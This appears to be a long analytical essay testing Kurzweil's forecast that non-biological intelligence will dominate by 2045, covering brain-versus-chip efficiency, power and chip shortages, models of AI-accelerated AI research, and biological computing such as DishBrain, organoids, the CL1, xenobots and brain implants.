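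If brains are 100 times as efficient as machines, conventional chips could catch up by about 2040 at their recent rate of improvement. Machines would then need 160 gigawatts to match all human brains, three times what the IEA expects AI to use in 2030. If brains are 1,000 times as efficient, conventional chips would still be about eight times less efficient than brains when they reached their estimated limit. Matching all human brains would then take about 1,200 gigawatts, a third of the electricity the world generated in 2025. If brains are 3,000 times as efficient, it would take as much electricity as the world generated that year.

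Sharma defines a brain-equivalent as 10¹⁶ operations a second and estimates that the AI computing available in 2024 equaled about a million of them. Reaching eight billion would take 13 doublings. At Kurzweil's recent rate of one doubling every sixteen months, that would happen in about 2041. If Sharma's starting figure is ten times too low or too high, the date moves to about 2037 or 2046, respectively.

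AI computing has recently grown much faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity doubles every seven months, which would bring the date forward to about 2032. But under the IEA's forecast, there would be too little power for such growth to last. If electricity for AI triples between 2025 and 2030 and chips become 40% more efficient each year, computing capacity grows about 16-fold, or doubles every 15 months, which is almost exactly Kurzweil's rate.

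### Power, chips and sunlight

Several shortages are holding back data centres in 2026. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will last until at least the end of 2027. Grid connections are also slow. Some American developers plan to build gas power stations beside their data centres, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

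Gas turbines are also in short supply after orders rose by 70% in 2025. A data centre with its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because its power use changes quickly and it has to run without interruption.

Money could run short too. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. The companies can't fund all of this themselves, so growth depends on whether investors still expect AI to pay off.

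Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but their local effects make expansion harder than one would expect from that figure. Our World in Data puts their share of electricity use above 20% in Ireland and above a quarter in Virginia. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

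The brain's efficiency matters more under these conditions than you would expect from the price of electricity. A company that can get only 100 megawatts can't quickly buy more power, even if electricity is a small part of its costs. More efficient chips would let it do more with the same connection. But the IEA thinks demand could exceed its forecasts after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded, so these limits seem more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

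Kurzweil's answer to the power problem is that solar and wind, doubling every four years, could meet all of humanity's needs by about 2034. The doubling time is about right, but the date is probably too early. Solar and wind produced roughly 4,600 terawatt-hours in 2024, while Our World in Data puts the world's total energy use at 177,000 terawatt-hours. At one doubling every four years, they would reach that total in about 2045. They could meet the world's needs some years earlier, because electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers.

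His argument works much better for AI alone. Solar and wind already produce over three times the 1,400 terawatt-hours that all human brains use in a year. Sharma estimates that a civilisation using the sunlight available to a planet would have about 500 times as much power as humanity uses now. But solar panels don't relieve a shortage of memory chips or transformers, and data centres that run on solar power need batteries or another supply at night.

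### Can AI speed up its own development?

Machines could overtake people much sooner if better AI makes AI research faster, and the faster research then produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop to find out when progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when the strength of the loop exceeds 1:

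loop strength = return on research × research gain per point of AI capability × points gained from better algorithms

They estimate the return on research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the staff and computing used to improve them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A model gains about 6.5 points when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The loop therefore reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

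Researchers have little direct evidence of how much each point helps. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI hadn't helped at all in early 2025, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. If each point had raised it by 15%, AI would have made research more than nine times as productive.

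A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9%, each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large. The series (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...) adds up to about 2.5, so an advance that comes from extra people or chips eventually produces about two and a half times its direct effect.

The threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how much AI algorithms improve each year, including 2.5 times for training large models and ten times for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still triple each year, the first estimate raises the threshold to about 18% per point, while the second lowers it to about 7%. The loop would already be self-sustaining at 9% if the threshold were 7%. But the fourfold gain in productivity is probably an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2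 to 4% per point.

### Do physical work and judgement cap the loop?

AI can improve its algorithms on existing chips, so this part of the loop needs little physical work. The economic part needs much more. Better AI brings in money for more chips and power stations, but people still have to mine the metals, build the factories and connect the cables. Robots can't yet do most of this, so physical work limits how fast the supply of machines can grow.

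It puts a much weaker limit on the number of machines that people can eventually run. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre needs 500 technicians, electricians and guards. About 1,600 of these centres would draw as much power as all human brains, and 800,000 people could run them. That is one in every 10,000 people alive, not counting those who build the centres or make the chips.

Experiments may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and models it didn't release. If AI produces a thousand good ideas but a company has the chips to test only a hundred, the extra ideas help only if the AI can also pick the best ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the self-improvement loop depends on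 how long an improvement takes to speed up later research. Slow experiments and construction lengthen that delay.

AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the other step.

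The need for human judgement is becoming less of a limit, at least for some decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, compares Claude with human researchers on choices that come up in AI research. The Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's models from 2025. This doesn't show that AI can set the direction of research, because choosing the next step in a project is easier to test than choosing which project will matter in five years.

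### The fast and slow readings

People who expect rapid acceleration can point to AI developers' own figures. Anthropic says the code its engineers add each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help.

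On the slower reading, more activity doesn't bring equally more progress. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples on a tree. The robot saves a lot of work at first, but running it twice doesn't double the harvest because it still can't reach the high apples. METR's speedrun results fit this model, since the agents did relatively well on small budgets and then fell behind.

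AI could also get much better at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, without improving as quickly at nursing or plumbing. In that case, AI research might accelerate while the rest of the economy changed more slowly.

In August 2025, before most of these measurements, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective computing, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. AI experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records gave it 8%. In a July note (METR, 2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration and hadn't found overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks.

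The evidence seems to fit a loop that is speeding up research but isn't yet self-sustaining. Kurzweil's forecast can hold even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining, because a doubling every sixteen months is exponential growth at a constant rate. A self-sustaining loop would bring a machine majority forward by years. Only a large slowdown in growth would threaten the forecast, for example if chips reached their efficiency limit while power remained scarce.

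### Never, not by 2045, or not mostly?

Biology's remaining advantages don't show that machines will never match living systems. No known law of nature prevents machines from being as energy-efficient as the brain, learning throughout their lives or repairing themselves. Even with the largest efficiency gap that Sharma considers, machines would need a large but physically possible amount of power. Engineers may still fail to build machines that both keep learning and repair themselves.

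The claim that it won't happen by 2045 is much more reasonable. By Sharma's figures, machines would come to hold most computing capacity between about 2037 and 2046, if growth continues at Kurzweil's recent rate for another decade or two. Software might take longer, particularly for jobs that people learn through years of practice, and robots still lack the dexterity for much physical work. Even if most thinking were non-biological by 2045, the merger that Kurzweil's 2024 definition requires could be far away.

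Biology's advantages give weaker support to the claim that machines will never make up most of the world's intelligence. Machines can add to the total amount of thinking without replacing anyone. If each of eight billion people had slightly more than one brain's worth of machine intelligence working for them, machines would supply most of the intelligence even if everyone kept their job. Preventing that would require a permanent limit on the supply of machines or the demand for their work. Governments could restrict data centres, or people might not want that much machine thinking, but neither limit follows from biology's advantages.

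## Could a Singularity be built from biological parts?

If living tissue has advantages over machines, engineers could use the tissue itself. Researchers have already trained neurons in a dish to play simple video games and built tiny robots from frog cells. Doctors can also connect a person's brain to a computer.

The human brain shows how much neurons can do, so no law of physics rules out a Singularity based on them. But neurons in a dish are hard to train and don't live long, and the equipment that supports them uses far more energy than the cells do. Improving people is also slow compared with the growth in computing power. Biological parts therefore seem unlikely to overtake chips by 2045. If they did, the Singularity Kurzweil predicts could still happen, but he could be wrong that most intelligence will be non-biological.

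### How neurons in a dish compute

Researchers usually turn skin or blood cells back into stem cells, then grow those into neurons on a plate covered with electrodes. An electrode can send a small pulse to make nearby neurons fire, and it can also detect when they fire. A computer converts information into pulses and the firing that follows into an answer or a move.

*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to use such a culture. In reservoir computing, the neurons respond to each input with a complicated pattern of activity, and an ordinary program learns what each pattern means, so the neurons don't have to learn anything. In closed-loop learning, the neurons' activity affects the pulses they receive next, and the neurons gradually change their connections.

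### DishBrain

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used closed-loop learning to teach neurons a simplified version of Pong, a game in which a paddle hits a bouncing ball. Their system, DishBrain, held roughly a million human or mouse cells. It repeated three steps:

1. **Input.** Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was. The choice of electrode indicated its height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated its horizontal position.
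2. **Output.** A computer compared the activity in other parts of the culture and moved the paddle up or down.
3. **Feedback.** After a hit, all eight electrodes gave the same brief burst of pulses. After a miss, the neurons received random pulses for four seconds.

The feedback relies on a theory that neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. If the theory is right, the random pulses make the activity that led to the miss less likely to recur.

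Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of play with the last 15 in 399 sessions. Rallies grew longer in the 239 sessions with living neurons, but not in the controls, which included neurons that received no information about the ball and dishes without cells. Human neurons began worse than most of the controls, so part of their improvement came from a poor start, but by the end both kinds of neurons beat every control group. The 239 sessions used only 20 cultures, so they were not all independent.

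A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested the feedback. Neurons improved significantly when they received predictable pulses after hits and random ones after misses. They didn't improve significantly if stimulation just stopped after a miss, or if the ball bounced back and play continued. The cultures also seemed to relearn the game in each new session rather than retain what they had learned.

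Much of the criticism was about wording. In the letter *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, 30 researchers (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) objected to the claim that the neurons showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a modest technical sense. The original paper defined it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Many ordinary learning programs would be sentient by that definition.

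It is also unclear why the neurons improved. The neuroscientist Takuya Isomura said in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* that the cells might have responded to some feature of the pulses other than their predictability. Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh called the experiment robust in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), but said the results were simple circuit responses.

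Even a material without cells can get better at Pong. Strong and colleagues (2024) connected a water-filled polymer gel to a similar game, and its play improved as ions moved through the gel and left a trace of earlier activity. Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice* puts the improvement at 10%. Better play alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, although DishBrain's control dishes make it likely that living neurons caused the improvement in that experiment.

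### Organoid intelligence

Flat cultures lack most of the brain's structure, so some researchers use organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues call the effort to compute with them "organoid intelligence". *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* proposes giving organoids inputs and tasks, then studying how their connections change.

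An early result came from Brainoware, a system that Indiana University researchers reported in 2023. It used an organoid as a reservoir and learned to tell eight speakers apart by their vowels with about 78% accuracy. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* explains that a conventional program decoded the organoid's responses.

The Swiss company FinalSpark rents access to organoids over the internet. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, researchers used FinalSpark's platform to classify Braille letters from a touch sensor. They got 61% right with one organoid and 83% by combining the responses of three.

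Size is a serious limit. Each of those organoids was about half a millimetre across, and filling the volume of a human brain would take around 18 million of them. Larger organoids tend to die in the middle because they have no blood vessels to carry oxygen there. According to *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, engineers are developing networks of tiny fluid channels to carry the oxygen instead.

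### What the CL1 can do

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, began selling a self-contained version called the CL1 in 2025. In the best-known demonstration, at a hackathon in early 2026, a graduate student programmed the neurons to play the 1993 shooting game Doom. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, reports that beginners can build something similar in seven to ten days. However, *Living Human Brain Cells Play DOOM on a CL1* (2026) quotes a report that the system was nowhere near ready for the hardest levels.

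In the most systematic test so far, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had 26 cultures play an easier game, looking for food on a grid of 36 squares. The pulses indicated whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or either to the right or behind, and the neurons' activity determined whether they moved forward or turned. The researchers tried about 1,300 settings for the pulses over some 4,000 hours and found 12 that produced consistent learning.

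With the best 1% of settings, the neurons' moves matched the smell signal 39% of the time in the first round and 53% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Choosing the best settings after seeing the results makes the gain look larger, and among the best 10% the match rose only from 35% to 42%. But when the researchers replayed the game in dishes without neurons, the match hardly improved.

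The neurons scored 1.18 to 1.25 times as high as a small artificial neural network given the same number of moves to learn from. The network needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that cultures also beat three standard learning programs at Pong when each program could practise for only 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes.

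These results suggest that even small cultures can have better sample efficiency than some AI methods. But researchers at Cortical Labs were involved in both comparisons, and limiting the practice favours the neurons. A computer can play thousands of simulated rallies in 20 minutes, while neurons have to play in real time. The network in the grid game had eight units in its hidden layer, compared with 100,000 or more living neurons. A programmer could also solve that game with a few simple rules.

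### The cost of keeping neurons alive

The CL1 has to keep its cells warm and fed as well as run the electronics that communicate with them. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 units and found that a typical one drew 22.7 watts, slightly more than a whole human brain. Their cultures contained up to 200,000 neurons. At the brain's average power per neuron, the cells themselves would need very little:

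200,000 neurons × 20 watts ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ 0.00005 watts

The whole device therefore used about half a million times as much power as its neurons probably did. A CL1 holds 800,000 neurons, according to hi-tech.ua's *Cortical Labs’ first biological PC has human neurons and silicon chip*. Even with that many neurons per unit, enough units to match one brain's neuron count would draw about 2.4 megawatts.

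With the best settings in the grid game, each move and its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds, so at 22.7 watts the device used about 140 to 270 joules per move. That is close to the 184 joules that AI models used for an average chat reply in measurements by Chung and colleagues. The device's figure excludes the energy needed to grow the cells and prepare their food.

These figures describe a small research device, and larger ones could share heating, pumps and electronics among many more neurons. Even so, counting only the neurons' energy is as misleading as counting only the energy a chip uses for arithmetic.

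Living neurons also don't last as long as chips, which can work for years. A CL1 culture lasts up to six months, and FinalSpark's organoids can last a little over 100 days. Neurons also need time to develop before they can be used, which took about three months for the human neurons in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

Engineers also cannot transfer what a culture of neurons has learned. Zhou and colleagues found that their best pulse settings also worked on other cultures, but each new culture still had to learn the game. This makes cultured neurons a clear example of Hinton's mortal computation. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* that engineers can change an artificial network's behaviour instantly by updating its weights, but need entirely new methods for living neurons.

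Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, told Spichak that training is the field's biggest challenge, though he expects biocomputers to be far more useful in ten years than quantum computers are today. Hartung thinks a biological system might need several years of training, as people do, so one that lived for only six months would die before its training was finished.

Companies are nonetheless beginning to build on a larger scale. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reports that Cortical Labs has opened a small data centre of CL1 units in Melbourne and is building another in Singapore. It also reports that any challenge to mainstream chips is years or decades away. For now, these systems are probably most useful for testing drugs and studying how neurons learn.

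### Robots made of living cells

Biological parts could also provide the self-repair and reproduction that Denton found missing in machines. In 2020, researchers at Tufts University and the University of Vermont made robots less than a millimetre wide from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos. A genetic algorithm searched in simulation for arrangements of cells that moved well, and the researchers built some of the best by hand. They named the robots xenobots after the frog, *Xenopus laevis*.

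Xenobots heal on their own. According to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, when researchers cut halfway through some of them, the wounds closed within 15 minutes and none died.

In 2021 the same group reported that xenobots could also replicate. They put clusters of frog cells into a dish with thousands of loose stem cells. As the clusters moved, they pushed the loose cells into piles, and within about five days the larger piles became new xenobots that could do the same. Round xenobots usually produced only one or two generations. A C shape found through a computer search gathered cells better and produced up to four generations.

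This is a very unusual form of reproduction because the parents neither grow nor divide. They are more like a robot that assembles copies of itself from finished parts. Replication stops unless the researchers supply fresh stem cells, which are much more complicated than the way the xenobots put them together.

Adult human cells, like frog embryo cells, can form such robots. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* reports that windpipe cells can form moving clusters without any genetic changes. These robots show that engineers can use the physical abilities of living cells, but none of them has a brain, so they aren't progress toward building biological intelligence.

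### Improving people

People already have working brains, so improving them could avoid most of the problems of growing neurons in a dish. One approach is for parents using IVF to choose embryos with higher predicted intelligence, which some companies estimate by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points on average. Better predictions could increase this gain, but a child conceived now would be about 18 in 2045. By then, computing would be more than ten thousand times cheaper at the recent rate Kurzweil gives.

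Gene editing could in theory change more at once. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disorder with a gene-editing drug they had designed for him alone. The drug targeted one harmful mutation in an organ that is easy to reach. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, many of them active while the brain is forming, and nobody has shown that editing an adult's genes can increase it.

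People who are already alive could use brain interfaces. Kurzweil expects people in the 2030s to connect their neocortex, which is most of the brain's outer layer, to extra computing power in the cloud. Current implants have the much more modest purpose of helping people with paralysis. In a 2024 study at the University of California, Davis, a man who had lost clear speech used 256 implanted electrodes to communicate at about 32 words a minute, with up to 97.5% of the words correct. Elon Musk's company Neuralink, whose implant has 1,024 electrodes, had about 20 trial participants in early 2026.

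A device with 1,024 electrodes has one for roughly every 16 million neurons in the cortex. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, going from a thousand channels to a million would take about 70 years. At one doubling every sixteen months it would take about 13 years, but a million channels would still reach only a tiny fraction of the cortex. An extended neocortex would also have to send detailed signals back into the brain, which is harder than reading signals from it.

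The forecast therefore looks very unlikely to come true on time, particularly since the nanorobots Kurzweil expects to make the connection don't exist yet.

Genetic improvements would add to biological intelligence, but interfaces would add mostly to the non-biological kind, because a brain connected to the cloud would do most of its extra thinking on chips. Successful interfaces would therefore make it more likely that most intelligence becomes non-biological, as Kurzweil predicts.

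### Is biology too slow to improve?

The futurist John Smart doubted that biological improvement could keep up. His essay, The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), appears on a website of Kurzweil's writings but responds to Kurzweil, whom Smart considered too optimistic about biotechnology. Smart expected people to reach their natural limits but not exceed them, because biology is "far too frail, slow, complex, and well defended" to change much in a reasonable time. Its defences include social customs as well as molecules. He also expected that by the time people could greatly improve their biology, technology would offer them more interesting options.

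Judging by chicken breeding, he seems to have been wrong about the limits but right about the speed. By 2005, breeders had produced meat chickens that grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed at the same age and on the same feed. Selection can therefore push a species well beyond its earlier range, though the heavier birds often have leg and heart problems. But this took nearly fifty years, even though chickens can produce a new generation every year. The same number of human generations would take more than a thousand years.

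Smart's argument applies less well to neurons in a dish, because researchers can change the cells, the electrodes and the training every few months instead of waiting for children to grow up. His point about frailty still applies, since an infection or a failed pump can destroy a culture.

The physicist Freeman Dyson was more hopeful about biology. In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he contrasted grey technology, such as factories and self-reproducing machines, with green technology, which uses living things. In *Our Biotech Future* (2007), he predicted that biotechnology would dominate the next fifty years at least as much as computers had dominated the previous fifty. For example, he imagined a plant with black silicon leaves. Most crops turn about 1% of sunlight into chemical energy, while the solar panels of the time captured about 15%. Such a plant might combine a panel's efficiency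 with the ability to grow from a seed.

Green technology would have an advantage in manufacturing because trees grow without a chip factory. It could transform energy and industry, as Dyson envisioned, even if most thinking still took place on chips. His silicon leaves also show that the most useful designs may combine green and grey technology.

### What counts as biological?

Hybrids like these make it harder to say what Kurzweil's forecast means. In 2010 Craig Venter's team made a bacterium's entire genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of another species, which then fed and reproduced like any other bacterium. Experts don't always agree on terms, either. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, four xenobot researchers explain how they use the word "xenobot". One treats it as another name for reconfigurable organisms, another calls a xenobot a proto-organism,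 and a third avoids the word altogether.

One way to classify intelligence is by the material it runs on. Kurzweil's word "nonbiological" suggests this rule, under which Venter's cell and the neurons in a CL1 would be biological. Another way is by origin, so that anything engineers designed or built counts as artificial. The choice matters most if engineered neurons end up doing much of the world's thinking.

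| What does most of the world's thinking | Non-biological by material? | Artificial by origin? |
|---|---|---|
| AI on chips | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered neurons in data centres | No | Yes |
| People with improved genes | No | Partly |
| People who do nine-tenths of their thinking in the cloud | Yes | Mostly |

The material rule can be hard to apply to a mixed system, because we have to find out what each part contributes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the programs that handled the pulses and spikes stayed fixed during each trial, so any learning had to happen in the neurons. In Brainoware, a conventional program learned to interpret the organoid's responses. Both systems contain living neurons, but more of the learning was biological in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

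People with mostly artificial cognition raise a different problem. Suppose someone's brain does one unit of thinking and their cloud extension does nine. If we classify thinking by the material that does it, 90% of that person's thinking is non-biological. But if we classify whole people, all ten units belong to a biological human, since the person still has a living body and brain. Kurzweil uses the first view to predict that non-biological intelligence will dominate, and something like the second to argue that the merged civilisation will still be human.

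The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if they rely on it as others rely on memory. By that standard, a person who constantly uses a chatbot may already have a partly non-biological mind, even without an implant. The merger in Kurzweil's 2024 definition would then have begun, though through a far slower connection than he predicts.

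A world whose machines ran on cultured neurons could have a Singularity in Kurzweil's 2005 sense, with technology changing fast enough to transform human life. Most of its intelligence would be biological if we classify it by material, but artificial, as Kurzweil forecast, if we go by origin. Biology's advantages would have changed what the machines were made of, but most thinking would still happen outside human brains.
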